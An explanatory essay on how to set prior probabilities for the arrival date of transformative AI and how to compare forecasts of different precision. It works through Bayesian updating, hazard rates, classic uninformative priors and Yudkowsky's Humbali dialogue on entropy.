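# Priors for the arrival date of transformative AI, and how to compare forecasts of different precision

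## What a forecast of an arrival date says

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it ever will. There are no past cases to count, and every analogy with earlier technologies can be disputed. People still forecast the date because governments drafting laws and students choosing doctorates need some idea of how soon it might come.

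Forecasters give widely different dates, and they are also forecasting somewhat different events. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord cites both forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). His own median is 2038, for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress.

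Forecasting the arrival date of transformative AI raises two questions. The first is what probabilities to assign to the possible dates before much evidence is in. The second is how to compare forecasts of different precision, such as a two-year window with a range of a century, or a month-by-month scenario with a single date. The second question already has some practical importance. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress more than AI experts had, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Nobody can yet score forecasts of the arrival date this way.

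### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Most of the methods for this problem are Bayesian: they treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by a fixed rule when evidence comes in. A small invented example has all the parts. A forecaster gives 30% to transformative AI arriving before 2030, and 70% to a later date or none at all. These are the prior, the probabilities held before a given body of evidence. Then a credible report comes out that research at a leading AI company has doubled its pace. How probable was such a report under each hypothesis? Say 40% if arrival is before 2030, and 10% otherwise. These two numbers are the likelihoods. They are probabilities of the evidence, so they need not add up to 100%. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales:

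$$P(\text{before 2030} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.4}{0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.12}{0.19} \approx 63\%$$

The 63% is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. The update depends only on the ratio of the likelihoods, so 4% and 1% would give the same 63% as 40% and 10%.

Something close to this happened in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027, absent a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Eli Lifland's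 own median for that milestone had been about 2030. The AI Futures Project, which produced the update, had also produced *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario whose lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Kokotajlo had given a probability of about 4% to trends accelerating in this way. That 4% corresponds to the 0.19 in the formula, the probability of the evidence averaged over every hypothesis the forecaster takes seriously. A figure that low leaves room for a very large revision, but the direction and size depend on which hypotheses made the evidence least surprising.

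Others changed their forecasts less. Zvi kept his probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using workplace data from OpenAI and Google, that AI does far worse on messy real research than the benchmark extrapolations imply, and that the gap is growing. People who share a prior can still disagree about how much weight to give a piece of evidence.

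### From two hypotheses to a curve of dates

The invented example had only two hypotheses. An arrival date has a continuum of them, plus "never". Write $T$ for the number of years from now until the event. There are four standard ways to describe a forecast of $T$:

- The cumulative probability $F(t) = P(T \le t)$ is the chance that the event has happened by time $t$.
- The density $f(t) = F'(t)$ is the probability per year around time $t$.
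- The survival probability $S(t) = 1 - F(t)$ is the chance that the event has not happened by time $t$. If "never" has a probability of 5%, then $S(t)$ falls towards 5% and stops there.
- The hazard rate $h(t) = f(t)/S(t)$ is the chance, per unit of time, that the event happens in the next short period given that it has not happened yet.

Any one of these determines the other three. For instance, $S(t) = \exp\left(-\int_0^t h(u)\,du\right)$. The cumulative form is the easiest to compare across forecasts. Epoch AI used it in an older review, interpolating where a forecast had only a few points.

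Density and hazard rate are easy to mix up. Suppose the chance of arrival is 10% in every year that begins without it. The survival probability after ten years is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. The hazard rate in the eleventh year is still 10%, but the density, which is the probability a forecaster should put on that year today, is only 3.5%, because the event will probably have happened before then.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, as Ord reports it, is a more realistic example. It concerns AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks", which the AI Futures Project calls top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI. Ord splits the forecast by US presidential term. The second column below gives his figures, and the other figures are calculated from them, assuming that about 2.8 years of the current term remained.

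| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Cumulative probability at its end | Survival probability at its end | Chance of arrival in the period, if not before | Same chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 72% | 28% | 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 37% | 49% | 15% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
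| After January 2037 | 24% | | | | |

The density is highest in the first period, at 10 percentage points a year compared with just under 9 in the second, but the hazard is highest in the second. Someone asking when transformative AI is most likely to arrive therefore needs the density column, while someone asking how worried to be if it hasn't arrived by 2029 needs the hazard column.

The table can also be used to calculate how a forecast should change as time passes. If January 2029 comes without TED-AI, Bayes' rule removes the first row and divides the others by 72%. The next term then has a 49% chance, the one after it 18%, and everything later 33%. The median moves from 2030 to just after January 2033. A forecaster who held this distribution in 2026 and has learned nothing else by 2029 should therefore name 2033, even though they may look like they keep postponing the date to avoid being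 wrong.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, and in August the project reported slightly shorter timelines again. The November update that Zvi quotes puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. The distribution in the table is therefore no longer Kokotajlo's view, but it remains a good worked example because Ord describes so much of its shape.

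### Mode, median and mean

The mode of that distribution, the single most likely year, is 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by that point. His median, the date with even odds on either side, was 2030. His 80% interval, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

The mode comes before the median because the distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of late dates. It cannot have a similar tail of early dates because the event has not happened yet, so the distribution starts at the present. The AI Futures Project adds that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows in later years, so the same uncertainty about how much progress is needed spreads over more calendar years.

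A mode also depends on the size of the bins. Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, which is in the current presidential term, but his most likely term was the next one, at 35% against 28% for the current one. Neither answer is wrong, but the difference makes the mode an unreliable basis for a headline.

Some newspaper coverage of *AI 2027* compared Kokotajlo's modal year with later estimates that were not modes. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, explained that the scenario stayed centred on 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, though his median had already moved to 2028. The Guardian and the Independent later compared this old mode with the output of the project's new model, which by default used Lifland's median estimates, not Kokotajlo's. The Washington Post compared it with Kokotajlo's own new median, around 2030. AI Futures Project's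 *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* compares his medians, which moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His forecast did move later, but comparing 2030 with 2027 overstates the change by a year, which is the gap between his mode and his median in April 2025.

The mean, the probability-weighted average date, is less robust than either. It equals the area under the survival curve, $E[T] = \int_0^\infty S(t)\,dt$, so the far tail can dominate it. If the last 24% of the probability in the table has an average date of 2050, the mean is about 2035. If that average date is 2100, the mean is about 2047. The choice of tail shifts the mean by twelve years without changing the median, and nobody has much evidence about which tail is right.

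If a forecast gives "never" any positive probability, it has no mean arrival date, because the survival curve levels off above zero and the area under it is infinite. One can average over only the cases in which the event happens, but that ignores the probability that it never does. A forecaster who thinks transformative AI has a 2% chance of ever arriving, and would arrive by 2030 if it did, would then look like an extreme believer in early arrival. The median still exists as long as "never" has less than a 50% chance, which is why most forecasters report medians, ideally with a few other percentiles.

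The other percentiles matter because listeners will guess them if the forecaster doesn't state them. Ord objects to summarizing Kokotajlo's view as "4 years" because almost everyone would take that to mean "between 3 and 5 years", when Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival within one year and a 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away.

### What "precise" can mean

People often praise or fault a forecast for being precise, and they can have at least four different things in mind.

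A forecast can be precise by giving a narrow window for the event. Amodei's "2026-2027" is two years wide, but his forecast is less precise in other respects, since "most likely" doesn't give a probability and "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" doesn't specify what would count. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* discusses Anthropic's prediction for a similar window, says it should be better operationalized, and gives its own operationalization about a 6% chance of coming true.

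The spread of a distribution is how widely the forecaster's probability is scattered over the possible dates. Amodei's clarification of February 2025, that such systems would come "almost certainly no later than 2030", implies a small spread, with nearly all the probability inside six years. Ord's spread is much larger, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 years to 100. Robert Wiblin reports that in August 2026 Ord still had a median of 2038 but could not rule out arrival within nine months. A forecaster with a large spread can still give a probability for a narrow window, since every distribution assigns some probability to every window. Ord, for example, puts about 1 in 5 on the next five years.

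A forecast can also be specific about things other than the date. *AI 2027* is the standard example. Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote down what it thought most likely on high-level matters, such as misalignment and government involvement, but then had to fill in many details that it knew to be individually unlikely, such as the particular goals the AI ends up with. Each added detail can only lower the probability of the whole story. Five independent details, each with even odds, reduce it to about 3% of what it was. The team was specific about events but spread its probability over a wide range of dates, and it never claimed to be confident of 2027.

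The last sense concerns whether the probability itself is a sharp number or a range. Redwood's 6% is sharp. The 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 is a range, though it may just collect several authors' sharp numbers. A single person can also hold a range if they find no reason to prefer 40% to 55% and decline to pick. Statisticians call this an imprecise probability. It differs from a large spread, which gives some probability to many dates, because it gives many probabilities to the same date. For example, someone tossing a coin they know is fair can't say how it will land, but can give heads a sharp probability of 50%.

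A forecast can be precise in four ways, in almost any combination, so "the more precise forecast" has no fixed meaning. Amodei gives a narrower window and a smaller spread than Ord, but Ord gives more exact numbers and a somewhat better idea of what would have to happen for him to be right.

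## What counts as an uninformative prior over dates

Strictly speaking, no prior over arrival dates is uninformative. Such a prior would express ignorance by favouring no date over another, which would make it an obvious shared starting point for Bayesian forecasters who read the evidence differently. Several distributions have some claim to be called uninformative, but over the same range of possible dates, they put the chance of arrival within ten years anywhere from under 1% to 90%.

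### Why ignorance works for dice

The usual rule for turning ignorance into probabilities is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to outcomes when nothing favours one over another. It gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, and each card in a shuffled pack a probability of 1/52 of being on top. John Maynard Keynes named the principle in 1921, but the idea is older. Odegard (2010), in *Ignorance and Equiprobability*, points out that Keynes used the name for three different principles, the first of which was Bernoulli's "principle of non-sufficient reason".

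Assigning equal probabilities to the faces of a die works partly because, as the philosopher of science John Norton notes in *Problems for Probability*, people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them hard so that the faces come up equally often. Someone who relies on this knows a lot about dice, so they aren't ignorant.

Another argument for giving each face of a die the same probability relies only on ignorance. Suppose someone repaints the die so that the 2 and the 5 trade places. A player who knows nothing that distinguishes the faces is in the same position as before, and should give "2" the same probability as before. But the face that now shows 2 used to show 5, so the two faces must have equal probabilities. The same is true of every other pair, so each face has a probability of 1/6.

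In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), the physicist Edwin Jaynes turned this relabelling argument into a general method. His premise was that two problems with the same prior information should get the same prior probabilities. The method is to find the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, such as swapping two labels, and then find the distribution that stays the same under those changes. Jaynes called such a set of changes a transformation group. The method requires judging that the problem is equivalent after the change, but not that two outcomes seem equally likely.

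### Why it fails for years

Swapping the labels 2027 and 2127 changes the forecaster's problem because the order of the years matters. Researchers in 2127 will have had another century to work on AI, and transformative AI can arrive in 2127 only if it has not arrived in any of the hundred years before.

One could instead require only that the prior stay the same when every date moves by a fixed amount, such as ten years. The flat distribution, which gives equal probability to every year on an endless time line, meets this requirement. But the shift also moves the present, whose date the forecaster knows, and nothing about AI suggests that a forecast made in 1926 should look like one made in 2026.

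A flat distribution over an unlimited future also isn't a probability distribution, because the probabilities of all the years can't sum to one. The sum is infinite if each year gets the same positive probability, however small, and zero if each year gets zero. Statisticians call a prior with an infinite sum an improper prior.

Improper priors, whose total weight is infinite, are often harmless. Someone who measures an unknown length with an instrument of known accuracy can start from a flat prior over all numbers, because the first measurement concentrates the posterior around the measured value and makes its total weight finite. A flat prior over arrival dates stays improper, because the only direct observation so far is that the event hasn't happened. That observation rules out past years but leaves infinitely many future years, all still equally weighted.

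Taken literally, a flat prior gives every finite range of dates a probability of zero, which is hard to reconcile with the claim to know nothing. Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009) describe this paradox in *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* and attribute it to reading an improper prior as a probability distribution. For transformative AI, that reading would mean being sure that it won't arrive in the next million years.

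A flat prior over infinitely many years can't sum to 1, but a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing a last possible year. The chance of arrival within any given period then depends on that cutoff. A flat prior that stops after 1,000 years gives about a 1% chance of arrival within ten years, and one that stops after 10,000 years gives 0.1%.

### Flat over what?

If everyone agrees that the arrival date lies between 1 and 1,000 years from now, a flat prior is proper, but "flat" still has more than one meaning. It could mean equal probability for equal numbers of years, so that the 2030s get as much as any later decade. It could also mean equal probability for equal ratios, so that 1–10, 10–100 and 100–1,000 years get a third each. This second prior is flat over the logarithm of the waiting time $T$, or log-flat, and its density in years is proportional to $1/T$.

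A third forecaster might think about speed. If progress is steady, $1/T$ is the share of the total remaining work done each year, which lies between 0.001 and 1. Someone with no idea how long the work will take also doesn't know how fast it is going, so they could just as well use a flat prior over the speed. The table shows what each choice implies.

| Flat over | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 100 years | Chance after 500 years | Median wait |
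|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years, $T$ | 0.9% | 9.9% | 50% | 500 years |
| Logarithm of years, $\log T$ | 33% | 67% | 10% | 32 years |
| Speed, $1/T$ | 90% | 99% | 0.1% | 2 years |

Suppose arrival takes between 1 and 1000 years. A prior uniform in years gives arrival within ten years a probability of $(10-1)/(1000-1)$, or about 0.9%. A prior uniform in the logarithm of years gives $\log 10/\log 1000$, which is exactly one third. A prior uniform in speed, the reciprocal of years, gives $0.9/0.999$, or about 90%, because arrival within ten years means a speed above 0.1 in a range from 0.001 to 1.

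The chance of early arrival also depends on the prior's endpoints. A log-flat prior from one year to a thousand years gives a 33% chance of arrival within ten years. Starting the range at one month instead raises that chance to 51%. Keeping the one-year start but extending the range to a million years lowers the chance from 33% to 17%, and few people have a firm view on whether the range should end at a thousand years or a million.

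In the nineteenth century, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that the same problem arises in geometry. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. The answer is 1/3 if "random" means choosing the chord's two endpoints uniformly around the circle, 1/2 if it means choosing its distance from the centre uniformly, and 1/4 if it means choosing its midpoint uniformly over the disc.

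Jaynes thought his method resolved this paradox. The problem doesn't specify exactly where the circle is, so the answer shouldn't change if the circle moves slightly while the lines stay put. Only one distribution meets that condition, and it gives a probability of 1/2. The method works for dates only if some change really leaves the forecaster's problem the same.

### Ignorance of the time scale

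The best candidate is a change of units. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the time scale on which AI develops, and one counts in years while the other counts in months. If they are in the same state of knowledge, they should use the same function for the prior. They must also agree about actual dates, since a wait of one year is a wait of twelve months. Write $f$ for the shared density and $q$ for the number of the second forecaster's units in one of the first's. The two conditions together require

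$$f(T) = q\,f(qT) \quad \text{for every } q > 0.$$

Setting $T = 1$ gives $f(q) = f(1)/q$, so the density must be proportional to $1/T$, which is the log-flat prior. Jaynes used this argument for an unknown rate, with two observers whose watches run at different speeds. It also works for a waiting time, because $\log(1/T)$ is $-\log T$, and a prior that is flat over one is flat over the other. Forecasters who use the log-flat prior therefore start from the same beliefs whether they think about time or speed.

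Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, doesn't accept that the two observers are in the same position, because they know how their units are related. Someone counting in minutes knows that their number will be a sixtieth of the number in seconds, so swapping the two descriptions does change something. Jaynes assumes that this difference is too small to matter. That may be plausible, but it makes his argument weaker than the one about the die, where there was no difference.

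A more practical objection for AI is that the argument applies only to someone who finds waits of ten seconds, ten years and ten billion years equally reasonable to consider. No forecaster does, because they know that engineering projects take years and that the AI industry works on a scale of months to decades. Jaynes conceded the same point about his own examples, since no earthly problem stays the same when its scale changes from the size of an atom to the size of the galaxy. He thought the $1/T$ form still held within whatever range a person was ignorant about, and that it became improper only because complete ignorance is an idealization. He treated it as the baseline for entropy, which measures how spread out a more realistic prior is.

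So the log-flat prior is a better candidate for an uninformative prior than the flat one, but its use is limited. It suits someone who can't say whether the wait is closer to five years or fifty, but has separate reasons for where the range begins and ends.

### Jeffreys, Haldane and an unknown rate

A forecaster can also put the prior on the hazard rate instead of the date. If each year has the same unknown chance $\theta$ of producing transformative AI, or in continuous time there is a constant rate $\lambda$, a prior over the rate implies a prior over dates. This seems to help, because $\theta$ must lie between 0 and 1, while possible dates extend indefinitely into the future. Thomas Bayes and Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior for an unknown chance like $\theta$, with every value equally likely, and Laplace's rule of succession follows from it.

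Two rivals give more weight to extreme values. The prior named after the biologist J. B. S. Haldane is

$$p(\theta) \propto \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}.$$

Jaynes derived Haldane's prior by imagining a population in which everyone holds a different belief about $\theta$ because each person has different information. When everyone receives the same new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds by the same factor. Jaynes defined total confusion as the state in which this leaves the overall distribution of beliefs unchanged. Multiplying odds by a constant shifts their logarithm by a constant, so the distribution must be uniform over the log-odds, which gives Haldane's formula.

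The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior halfway between Haldane's and the uniform one:

$$p(\theta) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}}.$$

Jeffreys's prior comes from a general rule that the prior should be proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish nearby values of the unknown quantity. The rule gives equivalent priors whichever variable one starts with, so it avoids the problem with years and logarithms. Robert and colleagues report that Jeffreys first suggested this prior with little justification and added that one might as well use the uniform prior, though he later criticized both the uniform prior and Haldane's as unsatisfactory.

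To see how much the choice matters, suppose that researchers have tried for 50 years without success and that the rate is constant. The table gives the corresponding priors for $\lambda$ and what follows from each.

| Prior | Density for yearly chance $\theta$ | Density for rate $\lambda$ | Chance in the next 10 years | Median further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | constant | constant | 17% | 50 years |
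| Jeffreys | $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$ | $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ | 9% | 150 years |
| Haldane | $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$ | $1/\lambda$ | undefined | undefined |

After $t$ years of failure, the chance of success in the next $s$ years is $1 - t/(t+s)$ with the uniform prior and $1 - \sqrt{t/(t+s)}$ with Jeffreys's. The median wait is three times as long with Jeffreys's prior, although the data are the same and both priors are standard ways of expressing ignorance.

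Haldane's prior gives no answer because it is improper, and the posterior stays improper until at least one success and one failure have occurred. With only failures, all the weight concentrates at a success probability of zero. Jaynes saw this as a strength. A chemist who finds that one sample of an unknown compound dissolves in water infers that the other samples will too, and Haldane's prior behaves in the same way. But applying it to a technology that nobody has built yet amounts to concluding, after the first year without success, that nobody will ever build it.

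Jaynes also showed that the uniform prior is what Haldane's prior becomes after one success and one failure, so he thought it appropriate for someone who already knows that both outcomes are physically possible. A forecaster who takes the human brain as proof that general intelligence is physically possible could defend the uniform prior on those grounds, but the prior would then reflect something they know about brains.

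Even Jeffreys's general rule leaves a choice between priors. It gives $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$ when applied to the number of successes in a fixed period. But the unknown rate $\lambda$ also sets the scale of the waiting time until the first success, and the usual prior for a scale is $1/\lambda$, which gives no proper posterior if there has been no success yet. A forecaster of transformative AI could describe the same 50 years as zero successes or as a wait that isn't over.

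### Norton's objection

Norton thinks it is hopeless to keep looking for the right uninformative prior, because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance.

Giving every option equal probability produces different answers depending on how the options are divided. Someone with no idea when transformative AI will arrive might divide the future into "by 2050", "between 2051 and 2100" and "after 2100 or never", and give each 1/3 because they have no reason to prefer any of them. If they merge the last two into "after 2050 or never", they still have no reason to prefer either option, so "by 2050" gets 1/2. Keynes described the same problem using a man who might come from France, Ireland or Great Britain. France's probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if Ireland and Great Britain are merged into the British Isles.

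The standard defence is that one way of dividing up the possibilities must be right. Norton finds this far-fetched, and adds that even if there were a reason to prefer one division, a sufficiently ignorant person wouldn't know it. He then gives an example in which no such reason can exist. A glass contains water and wine, and the ratio of one to the other is between 1/2 and 2. A flat prior over the ratio of water to wine gives a 2/3 chance that there is more water, while a flat prior over the ratio of wine to water gives a 2/3 chance that there is more wine. The two descriptions differ only in that the words "water" and "wine" are swapped, so nothing about them could justify using a flat prior for one and not the other.

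A log-flat prior does give even odds here, which a supporter of Jaynes might take as support for his approach. But Norton shows that symmetry arguments can also contradict each other. Suppose we know only that a quantity $x$ lies between 0 and 1. Both $1-x$ and $1-\sqrt{2x-x^2}$ have the same range as $x$, and applying either transformation twice returns $x$. Someone who knows only the range should therefore assign the same distribution to $x$ and to each transformed quantity.

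The first change turns values of $x$ below 0.2 into values above 0.8, so the chance that $x$ is below 0.2 must equal the chance that it is above 0.8. The second change turns the same values into values above 0.4, so the chance that $x$ is below 0.2 must also equal the chance that it is above 0.4. Both can hold only if there is no probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Repeating the argument with numbers other than 0.2 shows that the rest of the range has no probability either.

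Norton concludes that the symmetry arguments are sound but that it is a mistake to expect them to produce a probability distribution. In his account, an ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every claim that could be either true or false. They believe "transformative AI arrives by 2030" exactly as much as "it doesn't" or "it arrives by 2100". Probabilities can't do this, because the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the separate ways it could be true.

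This seems right about complete ignorance, but it has less force against actual forecasts. Norton accepts that someone in his state of ignorance couldn't get out of it by Bayesian updating, but nobody who forecasts AI is in that state. Forecasters know that thousands of people are working on the problem and that systems have been improving, and the argument doesn't affect probabilities based on such knowledge. They still can't defend a prior by saying that it contains no information. Norton suggests calling such a prior a "partial ignorance prior" at best, and a forecaster who uses one should be able to say what information it contains.

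### Sets of probabilities

A less drastic option is to keep probabilities but use a set of distributions instead of one. A person who can't choose between a flat and a log-flat prior can hold both, along with everything in between, and report the range of answers. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory of these imprecise probabilities in a 1991 book. A very large set then represents near-total ignorance, and in the extreme case it contains every possible distribution.

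The forecaster updates each prior in the set by Bayes' rule. For example, the hypothetical report of a doubled research pace was four times as probable if transformative AI arrives before 2030 as otherwise. If the forecaster's priors for arrival before 2030 ranged from 20% to 40%, the report raises that range to 50–73%, which is no narrower. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 80–91%, which is narrower.

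If the range runs from 0 to 100%, however, the report doesn't change it. Some priors in the set are close enough to zero to stay near zero after the report, and others are already near 100%. The same is true for any finite amount of evidence, so a person who starts with every possible prior can never learn anything.

To avoid this, the forecaster has to leave some priors out. One way, which Walley used in his models, is to allow any starting estimate but limit its weight relative to the data. Suppose every prior for the yearly chance $\theta$ carries as much weight as two years of data. At first the estimates range from 0 to 100%. After 50 years of failure, they range from 0 to $2/52$, or 3.8%. The range narrows a lot, but how much depends on the weight the forecaster chose. With ten years instead of two, the upper end would be 17%.

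Norton also objects to using sets of probability distributions to represent ignorance. He argues that they imitate it only indirectly, because each distribution in the set is still additive and ignorance isn't.

Some critics of AI timelines models recommend ranges because modellers who must enter a single number often choose between, say, 40 and 50 without a reason to prefer either. These critics would have them run every value from 40 to 50 through the calculation and report the resulting range. They accept that a forecaster may have good reason to prefer a median near 2030 to one of 2060, but no reason to prefer 2032 to 2034. Modellers can reply that exact inputs make their reasoning easier to inspect, and that nobody takes the second digit seriously. That reply would be more convincing if readers of forecasts usually ignored the second digit. A range can be just as explicit, and it shows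 the uncertainty instead of relying on readers to add it.

### Decisions and single numbers

The main argument for a single number is that people have to act. Jaynes took this from the decision theory of the statistician Abraham Wald. Once people have settled how bad each outcome would be, what the data are, and how probable the data are under each hypothesis, their choice between the remaining sensible decisions can depend only on the prior.

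Suppose a government can set up an AI emergency agency now. The agency costs 3 units and saves 10 if transformative AI arrives within five years, and nothing otherwise, so it is worth setting up if the chance of arrival in that time is above 30%. The government's advisers can only narrow the median wait to between 8 and 14 years. With a constant hazard rate, the five-year chance is then between 22% and 35%.

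If the agency cost 1 unit, every probability in the range would favour it, and if it cost 5, none would. At a cost of 3, some probabilities in the range favour it and others don't, but the government will still either set up the agency or not. Either way, it acts as if the chance were on one side of 30%. Postponing the decision doesn't avoid this, because the agency doesn't exist in the meantime.

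Supporters of ranges can add a rule for such cases, such as choosing the option with the least bad worst case, or treating both options as permissible. Under a worst-case rule, this government would reject the agency, which loses money on average at 22%. But the government would then be treating 22% as its actual estimate, though it has no more reason to believe that number than 35%. A single prior has the same weakness, but it is harder to see because the forecaster has already picked one number from the range. An adviser can give the government both the range and a best guess, and say that at a cost of 3 units the decision depends on the guess.

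## Whether ignorance favours vague predictions

Ignorance doesn't generally favour vague predictions, although they are easier to get right. "Transformative AI will arrive this century" is more likely to be true than "it will arrive in 2029", but making the safer claim doesn't necessarily make someone a better forecaster. Knowing very little also isn't a general reason to expect a late date.

### When a wider window is safer

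If one window lies inside another, the wider one is at least as probable. Arrival in 2029 is also arrival between 2026 and 2035, so no prior, whether flat, log-flat or any other kind, can give the year more probability than the decade.

A wide window can be less probable than a narrow one if it covers less likely dates. In Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026, the four years from January 2033 had a 13% chance, while the shorter period up to January 2029 had 28%.

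The width of a window also doesn't show who forecasts better. Suppose Ann says that transformative AI will arrive by 2100, and Ben says that it will arrive in 2029 or 2030. Ann's claim is more likely to be true, but she and Ben could have the same probability distribution over arrival dates and be describing different parts of it. The claim "it will arrive at some point or never" is certain to be true but gives no information. To compare Ann and Ben fairly, we need their probabilities for the same window, so that Ann gets no advantage from choosing a wider one.

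A more serious argument for vagueness is that people who know little should perhaps spread their probability over a wider range of dates. Doing so might mean expecting a later date.

### Humbali's argument

The best-known version of this argument comes from one of its critics. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) wrote a dialogue in which a character named Humbali presses the argument on Eliezer, who speaks for the author. They discuss a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy that estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need by comparing it with the brain and with evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These figures are now out of date. Toby Ord notes in an essay for Forethought that the average forecast for AGI on the prediction site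 Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about 5 over a five-year period. But Humbali's argument doesn't depend on the figures, and people still make it.

It has four steps:

1. Someone who expects AGI well before 2050 concentrates more probability on each year in which it might arrive than Open Philanthropy does.
2. Their distribution therefore has lower entropy, so they are more confident.
3. They might be wrong, and people who might be wrong should be less confident.
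4. They should therefore raise the entropy of their distribution, which moves its median later.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For a density $f(T)$ over the years until arrival, the usual formula is

$$H = -\int f(T)\,\ln f(T)\,dT.$$

A flat distribution over $N$ years has an entropy of $\ln N$ nats, which is 2.30 nats for ten years and 4.61 nats for a hundred.

Yudkowsky doesn't attribute the argument to Open Philanthropy. He wrote Humbali's part after meeting someone who was puzzled, even offended, that he hadn't moved his forecast towards Open Philanthropy's to the extent that he was unsure of his own.

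Raising a forecast's entropy can make its median earlier. A forecaster might be sure that AGI will arrive between 2047 and 2056 and consider every year equally likely. If she decides that she has been too confident and spreads her probability evenly over 2027 to 2056, her entropy rises from 2.30 to 3.40 nats and her median moves ten years earlier, from the end of 2051 to the end of 2041. Humbali's conclusion seems natural only because he is talking to someone with an early forecast, who has little room to spread probability towards the present.

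Yudkowsky replies that this argument would count even an overconfident forecast as humble. He imagines a forecaster who knows only that our species has existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, and who therefore guesses that it will take about 50,000 more. This distribution has very high entropy, so by Humbali's standard it should be extremely humble. But it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, and even Humbali admits that he would call the forecaster overconfident.

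The example works because a distribution that is vague about the date has to be definite about some deadlines. For instance, someone who gives even odds to arrival by 2050 and also to arrival by 2100 must be certain that it won't arrive in between.

Humbali then changes his standard. He says that a median about 30 years away, with the probability spread over the next century, is as uncertain as anyone can realistically be. In his view, anyone with a later median is too confident that AGI won't arrive within 30 years, and anyone with an earlier one is too confident that it will. This standard no longer depends on entropy, because Humbali has replaced it with his own forecast and called that the base rate. When Eliezer asks why people should fall back on that forecast rather than a poll of the public, Humbali can only point to the opinions of people he finds credible.

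### Entropy relative to what?

Humbali's argument also has a mathematical problem, which readers of the dialogue pointed out. The entropy of a distribution over dates is defined only relative to a base measure, the scale on which a distribution counts as flat. If $m(T)$ is the density of the base measure, the full formula is

$$H_m(f) = -\int f(T)\,\ln\frac{f(T)}{m(T)}\,dT.$$

The usual formula is the special case $m(T)=1$, in which every year counts equally. Setting $m(T)=1/T$ instead measures spread on the scale of the log-flat prior, which can reverse the ranking of two forecasts.

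Suppose one forecast is log-flat between 1 and 10 years from now and another is flat between 50 and 100 years from now. The table also gives the width of a flat distribution with the same entropy, to make the entropies easier to read.

| Forecast | Entropy in years | Equivalent flat width | Entropy in log time | Equivalent log-flat range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-flat over 1–10 years | 1.99 nats | 7.3 years | 0.83 nats | a factor of 10 |
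| Flat over 50–100 years | 3.91 nats | 50 years | −0.39 nats | a factor of 1.97 |

Measured in years, the late forecast is much more spread out, since it covers 50 years and the early one covers nine. In log time the early forecast is more spread out, because its latest date is ten times as far away as its earliest, compared with only twice as far for the other. (The negative value is no cause for alarm. It means that the forecast covers less than one unit of log time.)

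The two entropies are related in a simple way:

$$H_{\log}(f) = H_{\text{years}}(f) - E[\ln T].$$

The last term is the average logarithm of the wait, which is larger for later forecasts. Measuring in years therefore adds more to a forecast simply because it is later, and Humbali mistook this addition for evidence of humility.

Even if years are the natural unit, the distribution with the highest entropy, given no other constraint, is the base measure, provided its total weight is finite. Advice to raise one's entropy is therefore advice to move towards the base measure, which makes sense only if the base measure is already a good prior. If the base measure counts every future year equally, without end, no distribution has the highest entropy, because spreading the probability over more years always raises the entropy further.

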